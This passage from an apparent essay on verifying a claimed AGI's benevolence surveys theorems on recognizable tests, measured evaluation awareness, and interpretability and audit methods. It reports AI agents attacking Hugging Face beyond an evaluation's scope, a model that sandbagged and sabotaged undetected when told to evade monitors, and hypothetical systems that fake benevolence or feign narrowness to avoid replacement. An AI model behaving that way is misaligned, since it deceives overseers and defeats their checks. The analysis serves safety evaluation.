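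They describe an agent with two components. A reward function $R$ states how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions. An observer sees only the policy and has to find the pair that satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The warning about the fraud therefore has several explanations:

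- The system wants customers to prosper, and it chooses sensibly.
- It wants customers to be ruined, and it always chooses the action that serves its aims worst.
- It wants nothing, and it follows a fixed rule.
- It wants only to perform, in each situation, the exact action that it does perform.

Each of these can predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the silly ones aren't complicated, so they can't be rejected on that ground. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as a penalty, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. A program that describes the second explanation is therefore longer than one that describes the first by only two minus signs. The last two explanations may be even simpler than the first, since they require little more than a description of the behaviour. Program length depends on the programming language, as in Legg and Hutter's formula,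 so this part of the argument holds only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which those are.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy completely, so further observation can't help. She needs what they call a normative assumption, such as one about how rational the agent is.

The examiner's problem is different because she has seen the system in only some situations and wants to know its aims so she can predict what it will do in the others. If she knew the whole policy, she would know whether the system treated people well in every situation, and she might not care why. She also has good grounds to assume some rationality. A system that can replan a wedding around a rail strike is evidently good at reaching goals, so it is unlikely to always defeat its own purposes.

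But a competent system that wants something the customer would hate might also warn him about the fraud, to win his trust. Assuming that the system is competent rules out malicious behaviour that would defeat its own aims, but makes it more plausible that a malicious system would behave well until it had a better opportunity.

### A theorem about recognizable tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal account of when tests can't distinguish good aims from bad ones.

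1. A test regime $E$ is the whole procedure, including the questions, the tools and the time limit. It can produce only a finite set of histories, which are records of inputs and replies.
2. Each hypothesis $\theta$ about the system's aims predicts how it would act in every possible history, including those that the test can't produce.
3. A signal $z$ is anything the system can detect that is correlated with being tested. It might be the wording of a question or the time of day. The system need not be certain that it is being tested, or even have the concept of a test.
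4. The system's next action may depend on both the history and the signal, so its policy is $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$.
5. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under $E$ if they assign the same probability to every record that the test could produce. The indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that no result can separate from the true one. The test can identify the system's aims only if this set has a single member.

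Santos-Grueiro then works out how probable a whole record is. Let $w_z$ be the probability that the system detects signal $z$ during the test. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the examiner gives the $i$-th input in the record, given what came before, and let $s_i(\theta,z)$ be the probability that the system then gives the recorded reply. A record with $t$ replies has the probability

$$\sum_z w_z\prod_{i=1}^{t} q_i\,s_i(\theta,z)$$

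Only the last factor depends on the system's aims. If two hypotheses about those aims give that factor the same value for every history and signal that can occur during the test, they give every record the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

For example, an examiner gives the system access to invented bank accounts to see whether it steals. One hypothesis is that it never steals, and another is that it steals unless the balance is a round number. The examiner made up the accounts in a hurry, so every balance is a round number. Under both hypotheses, the system will leave all 10,000 accounts alone. If she thought the first hypothesis nine times as probable as the second before the test, she should still think so afterwards. The test almost rules out some other hypotheses. A system that had an independent 1 percent chance of stealing from each account would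 leave all 10,000 alone with a probability of about $2\times10^{-44}$.

Under the second hypothesis, the system may have learned to be careful from training examples that happened to contain round numbers, and never learned to be careful elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility and distinguishes it from strategic behaviour, but we can't tell from results inside the test which of the two is present.

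He also simulated a software agent that has to reach a goal on a grid without touching lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, while in real use they are there only half the time. One version of the agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In real use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.381 percent.

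The theorem has three assumptions: the examiner observes only a finite set of histories, the system can respond to the signal, and two hypotheses agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere. The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, so the proof is short. The proof does not strictly need a signal, since two hypotheses can always differ on some input that nobody tried. The signal matters because it lets the hypotheses differ on *every* real case, however many test cases the examiner adds.

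So the important question is whether real systems meet the assumptions. One objection is that training favours simple solutions, so it would rarely produce a system with one rule for tests and another for real use. Santos-Grueiro responded by training a small language model to follow two such rules, which shows that these systems are possible but not that ordinary training produces them.

Santos-Grueiro calls his result conditional, not a universal impossibility, and says that tests could in principle identify the aims of a system too simple to respond to its context. On his view, tests still find real failures and measure how a system behaves under test conditions. He doesn't claim that good conduct implies deception.

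He also proves a bound that suggests how to improve a test. Let $V$ be the largest difference, between tests and real use, in the probability that the system's action falls in any given set. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the signal and the fact of being tested, which measures how much the signal reveals. If tests and real cases are equally common, then

$$V\le\sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.005 (in natural units), no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in a test. The examiner should therefore make her tests look as much like real use as possible. She can copy the odd balances of real accounts and hide her tests among ordinary work. But the bound helps her only if she has thought of everything the system might notice. In Bostrom's story, moreover, the signal is the system's own power, and she can't find out how the system would behave with real control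 of a power grid without giving it that control.

### Faults that appear once in a million inputs

A fault can also escape the tests by chance, without any signal. Suppose it appears on one input in a million, and the examiner draws inputs at random from those the system will meet in real use. The probability that it shows at least once in 10,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

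She has a 1 percent chance of seeing it. She needs about three million tests for a 95 percent chance, by the rule of three. At one test a second, they would take 35 days.

That is feasible, but it's easy to make a fault much rarer. If every request contains a random six-digit reference number and one particular number triggers the fault, it appears once in a million requests. If the number has twelve digits, she needs about three trillion tests, which would take 95,000 years at the same speed. She can do better by searching for faults instead of testing at random, for instance by hiring people to think of the inputs most likely to cause harm. This may work very well, but she can't report a percentage, because nobody knows how likely those people are to think of the input that triggers the fault.

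A fault that occurs once in a million requests would occur about ten times a day in an assistant that answers ten million requests a day. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that repeated use turns very small failure rates into many failures, and that a single failure could spread if systems copy themselves.

### Measured evaluation awareness

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns what a system could do if it detected a test. Developers have also tried to measure how often their models detect one. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

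More detailed figures appeared in 2026 in system cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of a model. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes Anthropic's card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's researchers looked for signs in the model's internal activity as well as in its output. They found internal signs that it was considering the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from their main behavioural tests. They also counted individual turns of conversation:

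| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Statements in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8 percent of turns, but the output reflected them in only 0.3 percent of turns. An examiner, who must rely on the output alone, would have missed about 96 percent of these cases.

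Cards for other models contain similar findings. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, which appeared to affect its behaviour only modestly. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

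A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. To investigate whether noticing tests affects the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing them. The system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other measures. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attempts at misuse.

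Großmann cites a related experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Both findings suggest that awareness of tests can make a model look safer than it is, but neither shows that any of these models was hiding bad aims.

The examiner can look for the same effect from outside by writing some tests that are obviously artificial and others that closely imitate real work, with the same temptation in both. If the system behaves better in the artificial ones, its conduct depends on signs that distinguish them from the imitations, and she should trust its earlier good results less. If it behaves equally well in both, either its conduct doesn't depend on such signs or it recognised the imitations as tests too.

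### Two arguments that nobody can verify benevolence

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita drew a much broader conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that the theory of computation rules out verifiably safe AGI.

His main tool is Rice's theorem. Suppose an algorithm could always decide correctly, from a program's code, whether the program answers every request safely. For any program $H$, you could write a new program that first runs $H$ and, if $H$ finishes, answers requests safely. If $H$ runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it fails the condition. You could therefore find out whether $H$ finishes by running the algorithm on the new program. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the safety checker can't exist. The same argument applies to any property of a program's behaviour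 that some programs have and others lack.

Under the theorem, no single procedure works for *all* programs, but people may still be able to check a particular one. For example, a program that replies "Good morning" to every request is safe, and anyone who reads its code can confirm this in seconds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could check a single fixed, finite system by searching through all its possible states, though the search may be too long to be practical. Chess, for instance, is finite but has about $10^{44}$ positions. Some finite systems are very hard to check, but the stranger's system may not be one of them.

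The examiner would have trouble even with an easy case, because she doesn't have the code. A machine could behave well for exactly a million sessions and then change. She can't rule this out by testing unless she knows the machine has too little memory to count to a million, which is a fact about its internals.

Gumbau Mezquita's second main result is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-rewriting system whether its next change will keep it safe. He argues that a second AGI couldn't solve this problem, because it would need to be certified too. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

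This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a system can rewrite any part of itself except a lock that blocks every payment above $100 until a person approves it. If the lock is sound, one could prove that no payment above $100 will go out without approval, whatever else the system learns. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply when designers permit only certain changes, though he thinks this makes the system somewhat less able to improve itself. He also says that whether a particular system becomes unsafe is an empirical question, which no general theorem can settle.

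Benevolence, however, is much harder to define than a limit on payments. Großmann begins his November 2026 position paper with this difficulty, arguing that people's values differ, conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves change them. Judging a system by its consequences creates a further problem. He imagines an AI inventing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. Nothing would have been wrong with this by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if transformers eventually caused great harm, somebody could still look back and call the AI misaligned. He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known in advance.

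The examiner should therefore ask the stranger to write down what he means by "benevolent" before she starts, as she did with "AGI". She doesn't need a complete theory of human values, because some cases are clear. People disagree about whether a kind friend would tell you that your novel is bad, but hardly anyone thinks a benevolent system would empty your bank account.

Großmann next argues that nobody can guarantee good conduct across open-ended conditions. His argument is more modest than his title, because he accepts that the mathematical results cover the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Lastly, he argues that well-behaved systems can do harm collectively. Thousands of assistants might each help one resident write a polite objection to a new road, and together overwhelm the planning office. This doesn't count against any one assistant's benevolence,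 but it means the stranger's system could be as kind as he claims and still cause serious problems once thousands of people used it.

### Evidence that refutes the claim

Tests can still show that a system is *not* benevolent, or at least not safe to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI didn't need to know the model's aims to make this decision. The case also shows that a capable model doesn't always behave well under test, even when doing so would have helped it get released.

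Großmann quotes a more explicit example from METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. One of them stated that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

We usually don't have such a statement, and harm alone doesn't prove bad aims because, as Großmann points out, an aligned system can cause harm by accident. If the stranger's system sends a customer's money to the wrong account, it may have misread a digit. But the stranger can't use this excuse very often, because each mistake is evidence against his other claim, that the system is an AGI. The examiner can also look at who benefits from the mistakes. A waiter who is just bad at adding up bills should overcharge about as often as he undercharges.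 The chance that twenty such mistakes would all favour the restaurant is about one in a million.

Even a failure can mislead examiners. Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, but they might think they had learned something important and trust its successor more, even though the successor could have similar aims. This seems far-fetched for present systems, but an examiner who finds and fixes one fault shouldn't assume it was the only one.

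### How long a pretence could last

One reply to the worry that a system could fake benevolence is that pretending is hard. A spy has to remember his lies, and most swindlers eventually make a mistake. If a pretender gives itself away in one test out of a thousand, 3,000 independent tests have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it. A long clean record is therefore good evidence that a system is not a clumsy pretender.

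Pretending to be benevolent can also require a system to give up something it wants. Suppose the examiner leaves the system an apparent opportunity to copy itself to another computer. If it wants to escape and believes the opportunity is real, it has to pass up that chance to keep its reputation. The examiner can repeat this with different temptations, and each refusal makes it less likely that the system is malevolent and impatient. But a patient malevolent system may still refuse because it expects a much better opportunity later, and one that suspects a trap loses nothing by refusing.

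The comparison with spies also assumes that the system is constantly suppressing what it would rather do. The agent in Santos-Grueiro's simulation has nothing to suppress, because it simply follows one rule when it detects guardrails and another when it doesn't. It could do this indefinitely without strain. Similarly, an AI that cooperates because cooperation currently serves its aims doesn't have to sustain a pretence.

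### The Elicit question

Ordinary users of AI face a version of the examiner's problem. In *How can I determine that Elicit is not some weak AGI's attempt*, a question on the forum LessWrong, a user asks how to tell whether Elicit, an AI tool that helps people find and summarize scientific papers, is really an AGI trying to take over the world. The user supposes that if Elicit were an AGI, its best plan would be to pretend to be a narrow tool, because its developers would then be less likely to replace it and more likely to give it upgrades and computing power.

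The stranger may be exaggerating when he says that his system is an AGI. The worry about Elicit is the opposite, that it may be hiding what it can do. Poor results on difficult tasks would not rule this out, because a system can fail on purpose.

A commenter replied that people oversaw Elicit and that its answers cited real papers, so users could check them. The commenter added that an intelligent system isn't guaranteed to succeed at manipulating people, and that many of the techniques are familiar from human manipulators. But to detect manipulation reliably, you would need to understand the subject about as well as the system does.

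This is true of some kinds of manipulation but not others. You can check a proof you couldn't have found yourself, and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Omissions are harder to detect. If Elicit lists eight real studies that favour a drug and leaves out a ninth that found it dangerous, every statement it makes can be true. You would notice the omission only if you already knew about the ninth study or found it some other way. The examiner can test for omissions on topics where she knows the literature thoroughly, but not on topics where the system knows more than anyone she could ask.

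### Why we trust strangers

Another reply is that we can judge people only by their behaviour, too. You get into a taxi even though you can't inspect the driver's aims. If this is reasonable, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

However, we know a great deal about taxi drivers that isn't in their behaviour. They grew up among other people and usually want roughly what other people want. They can be arrested, and no driver is strong enough to defy everybody else. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which shows that they share normative assumptions. We apply these assumptions to a driver without noticing. The examiner doesn't know whether the same assumptions fit the stranger's system, because she doesn't know what the system is or where it came from.

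We also trust people less when more is at stake. A bank will let a new clerk serve customers within days, but it may require a second signature on a large transfer even from a manager who has worked there for twenty years. The examiner can treat the system similarly. If it has handled thousands of small payments honestly while a person approved each one, she has good reason to let it continue under the same conditions. If she drops the approval because of that good record, she changes the conditions under which the system earned it.

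## What knowledge of internals and origin would add

Suppose the stranger now offers to open his files. The examiner has spent months designing tests to rule out rival explanations of the system's success, and some of the facts the stranger withheld would rule one out in an afternoon.

### What each fact about origin rules out

Hidden people can help a machine only if they can communicate with it. Block gives the example of a two-way radio, which replies sensibly when an intelligent person is at the other end. If the examiner runs the system on a computer in a guarded room with no network connection, and it still proves theorems, nobody outside is supplying the proofs. Isolation also stops the system from forwarding her questions to a commercial model. She should look inside the casing too, because the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a chess master hidden in its cabinet.

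The training data would help her find out whether the system had stored her answers or practised on the test. A computer can easily find exact copies of her problems in the data, but it may miss a chessboard puzzle rewritten as a story about bathroom tiles. The data are probably more useful for choosing new tests, because she can pick a subject that barely appears in them and see how quickly the system learns it. She could also use them to roughly estimate the system's priors and experience, which she needs if the stranger uses Chollet's definition of intelligence.

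The maker's name would let her look up its earlier products and check whether it had paid for any of the tests. The name wouldn't rule out a known model under a new label, because a company can rebrand somebody else's model. To rule that out, she needs the training history, which shows whether training started from random weights or from an existing model. Tests of model identity often can't settle this, since a little further training can stop a model from matching the one it was built from.

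Records of computation are mainly useful for checking the other records. If the stranger says he trained the system from scratch, but his bills cover only a hundredth of the chips and electricity used to train similar models, then either he has found a far more efficient method or somebody else did most of the training. The machine's storage also limits how many prepared replies it can hold. A computer with 10 terabytes of storage can't hold a 100-petabyte table of replies to predictable questions.

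### How far the records move the odds

None of these facts shows that the system can do anything, so the examiner has to combine them with her tests. Suppose she starts with four hypotheses. The system may be general, a specialist trained on the test she is known to use, a front for hidden people, or a relabelled known model that falls short of AGI. She writes a fresh test with a tight deadline and estimates how likely each would be to pass. If $E$ is a pass, the probability of any hypothesis $H_i$ afterwards is

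$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a pass and the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General system | 10% | 0.9 | 39% | 60% |
| Specialist trained on the test | 50% | 0.1 | 22% | 0% |
| Hidden people | 10% | 0.3 | 13% | 0% |
| Relabelled known model | 30% | 0.2 | 26% | 40% |

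For the general system, 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09. The products for the other three explanations are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06, so the total is 0.23 and the probability of a general system is 0.09/0.23, or about 39 percent. The stranger then produces records of the training data and of the system's isolation, which rule out the specialist and the hidden people. Only 0.09 and 0.06 remain, so the probability rises to 0.09/0.15, or 60 percent. Without the test, the same records would have raised it only from 10 to 25 percent.

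If she set a second fresh test instead of using the records, its result probably wouldn't be independent of the first. Experts who were good enough to pass the first test will probably pass the second, and so will a specialist whose training happened to cover problems like hers. If the two results were independent under every hypothesis, a second pass would raise the probability that the system is general from 39 to 76 percent, more than the records would. But if anything that passes once has a 90 percent chance of passing again, the second pass leaves the probability at 39 percent.

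If the training history also ruled out a relabelled known model, the formula would put the general system's probability at 100 percent. That would be wrong, because she assumed that the four hypotheses cover every possibility. If she had instead moved 5 points from the specialist to "something I haven't thought of", with a 0.5 chance of passing, ruling out all three named alternatives would leave the general system at about 78 percent.

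### Whether the records can be trusted

The stranger could also forge the records. Suppose a stranger presenting a specialist or a team of hidden people would succeed in forging convincing records one time in five, and honest records always look clean. The probability that the system is general then rises to 54 percent instead of 60. If forgery always succeeded, the records would be worthless and the probability would stay at 39 percent.

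A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents were accurate. It helps if the maker must file the record before knowing what they will want it to show. Anthropic (2023) proposed something like this to the United States government. Developers would confidentially register large training runs with their home government before starting them, with details including the type of model, the computing equipment and the expected completion date.

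An auditor could check a training history by repeating parts of it. If the maker had saved the model at 10,000 stages, the auditor could choose 300 at random, rerun the training from each to the next saved stage, and check that the weights nearly matched. By the rule of three, this would probably expose a history in which 1 percent or more of the stages were false. But a maker could train the model on the test problems in a single stage, which 300 checks would have only a 3 percent chance of including.

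The examiner also has to know that the records describe the system she tested. The auditor can check this by comparing a hash of the recorded weights with a hash of the weights on the computer in the guarded room. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes.

Makers often refuse such audits because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. Auditors can run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Contracts and laws can penalize disclosing secrets, as they do in financial auditing. An auditor whom both sides trust could even confirm, without telling the examiner who built the system, that it had no outside help and was not a modified copy of a known model.

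Some outside reviews have relied heavily on evidence supplied by the company under review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. A reviewer can look for contradictions in such evidence, but a dishonest company could withhold an important document.

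Reviewers who work inside the company are harder to mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both pledged to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Later that month six companies signed a White House document of voluntary commitments, in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

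By mid-October, six METR employees had offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR still has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it could verify much about a model's origin without knowing its full design.

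OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It offers them source code, training data and saved versions of its models, depending on what each assessment needs, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). These are most of the records the examiner wants from the stranger. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

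Under its terms, Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then treat an unexplained refusal as a reason for doubt.

Commercial ties and trade secrets create further difficulties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, though the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) says that information a company regards as a trade secret may also be relevant to judging a model's risks. The same is true of judging a claim of AGI,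 because a new training method could be both the stranger's most valuable secret and the best evidence that his system is new.

### What inspection can find

An examiner who sees only behaviour can find a fault only by finding an input that triggers it, while someone who understands the computation can sometimes find evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An examiner could compare thousands of its answers to conservatives and liberals without seeing a difference. Someone with access to the model's internal activity could train a program to guess a user's politics from it. If no such program could do better than chance, the model would probably lack the information it needs to flatter users this way.

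An inspector with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search for inputs that make the system fail, which is usually much more efficient than trying inputs at random. She can also see whether the system uses a dispatcher to send questions to several narrow programs.

Access to the weights also makes failures easier to interpret. Suppose the system fails every question about chemistry, and the examiner suspects it is holding back. She trains it further on twenty examples, and it then answers thousands of varied questions correctly. Twenty examples can't teach that much chemistry, so the system must have had most of the knowledge already. Casper and colleagues recommend this method, called fine-tuning, for finding dormant abilities that could be harmful.

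They acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) has since described a way to read some of what Anthropic's models are processing but not writing. For each position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The numbers in the middle layers have no obvious meaning.

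Gurnee and colleagues interpret them by calculating how a small change in the list would affect what the model might say, either immediately or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens uses $J_\ell$, the average effect of a middle layer on the final layer over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a middle layer's list of numbers by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final calculation gives a ranking of the tokens that the list makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out concepts that the model is ready to mention in general, not just in the text it is reading. When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only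 the numbers, but the lens also picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

These concepts seem to form a shared workspace, similar in some ways to the one an influential neuroscience theory attributes to the brain. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent, according to a summary by Anthropic. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The examiner could test whether the model is a bundle of unconnected specialists only indirectly, by setting tasks that combined several skills. This experiment gives more direct evidence that it is not, though it does not show how capable the model is.

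Inspection may add even more to an assessment of benevolence. The lens revealed signs of intent in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the workspace of one that was disposed to write malicious code. In other tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared when a model seemed to recognize an evaluation. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious tendencies that the model had not shown before.

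Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies when a system can respond to a signal that it is being tested. An examiner who sees only behaviour can only try to hide every such signal, but one who can inspect the internals may be able to remove the system's awareness that it is being tested. In the earlier example, behavioural tests could raise the examiner's confidence that the system has good aims from 60 to at most 86 percent. If an inspection would expose well-hidden bad aims half the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would then raise her confidence to 92 percent. Nobody knows how close real inspections come to that accuracy, and faults that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than faults nobody expects.

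Gurnee and colleagues call their lens approximate and incomplete. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Outsiders have had some chance to examine the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache explain that they questioned one of the researchers over several rounds. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries. The researchers have also published readings from open-source models.

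### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can more easily follow what many models are doing by reading the *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Outside evaluators relied on this text to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford noted in an interview with Jeremy Kahn for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (2026). The examiner may never see it, because the stranger can show her only the answer.

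In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

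These results mostly show what Astra *can* do when people tell it to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's chain of thought learns less than she would from the same result with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that auditors need to do more than read the chain of thought.

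Part of Astra's design could make the problem worse. An ordinary reasoning model writes down a step, and the text passes through all the layers again to produce the next one. Kahn explains that in a "looped" model, the output of a group of layers returns to the same group several times before the model writes anything, so some of the reasoning leaves no text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. The looping may have contributed to the decline, but a model with more control over its writing would be harder to monitor even without looping.

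Some hidden behaviour can escape even an inspector who has full access to a system's internals.

### Whether internals could settle the claim

If the stranger defines AGI by performance, the examiner needs to know about the system's internals and origin only to rule out cheating and other misleading explanations. If he defines it by mechanism, she also needs to know which mechanisms make up general intelligence, and there is no generally accepted theory of this.

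In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar shows how widely existing theories disagree about a hypothetical robot whose artificial brain turns every input into the same output as yours would, but by very different processes. A behaviourist says the robot has a mind like yours because it is disposed to behave as you do. An "input-output functionalist" agrees, because the robot's brain has the same inputs and outputs as yours. A "mainstream functionalist" denies or at least doubts this, because the processing in between is different. An "organicist" denies it because the robot isn't a living organism.

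All four could have a complete description of the robot's brain and still disagree. Pelczar argues that the processing in between doesn't matter, though he says most theorists currently think it does. These views concern conscious, intelligent minds, and a system that meets a performance definition of AGI may not have such a mind. But anyone who thinks general intelligence depends on a mechanism has to answer much the same question.

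Block uses an imaginary case to show that a system needn't resemble the human brain to be intelligent. We meet Martians who behave just like us, but psychologists then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language with simpler rules of inference. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians weren't intelligent.

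Block thinks his lookup table isn't intelligent, but he claims only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, not that all intelligent behaviour must come from the same kind. An inspector can therefore use his argument to reject a system that turns out to be a table, but not to accept one that turns out to be something else, because Block has no positive account of the processing that intelligence requires.

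Even rejecting Block's table as unintelligent depends partly on facts about people. Block isn't sure what he would say if humans turned out to process information exactly as the table does, but he allows that he might have to call it intelligent if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us. He reasonably thinks psychology has already shown that we don't work that way. Still, we can't judge a machine's mechanism without some knowledge of our own.

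Vannacci also objects that the *Nature* article by Chen and his co-authors treats people and language models as equivalent black boxes. He argues that people built language models on known principles, whereas our concept of intelligence comes from human beings.

Vannacci is right that the two cases are not symmetrical, and the examiner should use anything she knows about how a system was built. But the known principles describe how the model learns, not what it has learned. A school's timetable shows how many hours of algebra a pupil had, but not whether she can solve an equation. Gurnee and colleagues had to discover the shared workspace by experiment because it emerged during training rather than by design. Vannacci concedes that the complexity of language models makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. Until someone can retrace them, "it predicts the next word" correctly describes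 the model's task but leaves most of its method unknown.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio raises a different objection to the *Nature* article, based on how language models are made. He argues that engineers built them to produce language that looks like a sign of thought, so judging them by the same signs is circular. This is a good reason to give less weight to fluent conversation, which is weak evidence of thought if training for plausible language can produce it without thought.

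The objection is much weaker for results whose correctness doesn't depend on how plausible they seem. A false proof doesn't become valid because it sounds like a mathematician's, and Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't. He still denies that the models are intelligent, because he thinks intelligence requires an inner state that makes discernment possible. The models' developers have always had access to the weights, but this hasn't ended the dispute, partly because people disagree about what evidence in the weights would settle it.

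Some supporters of a definition by mechanism hope to settle the question by looking for general search inside a model. They would first have to define general intelligence precisely, perhaps as a procedure that can take almost any goal, generate possible plans and compare them. An inspector who found a candidate for that procedure in the weights could check whether the model used it for unrelated subjects, such as contracts and chemistry, and whether disabling it damaged performance in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues did a similar kind of experiment when they suppressed the workspace, though a shared workspace is not the same as a general search procedure.

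The definition will be hard to get right. A chess program will qualify if the definition includes every kind of search, since it searches through possible moves, but a definition that is too strict may exclude people, who often solve problems by recognizing them instead of comparing plans. Researchers would have to test a proposed definition on systems that they already accept as generally intelligent. At present the only uncontroversial examples are human beings, and we recognize their intelligence mainly by what they do.

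## A worked case: the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

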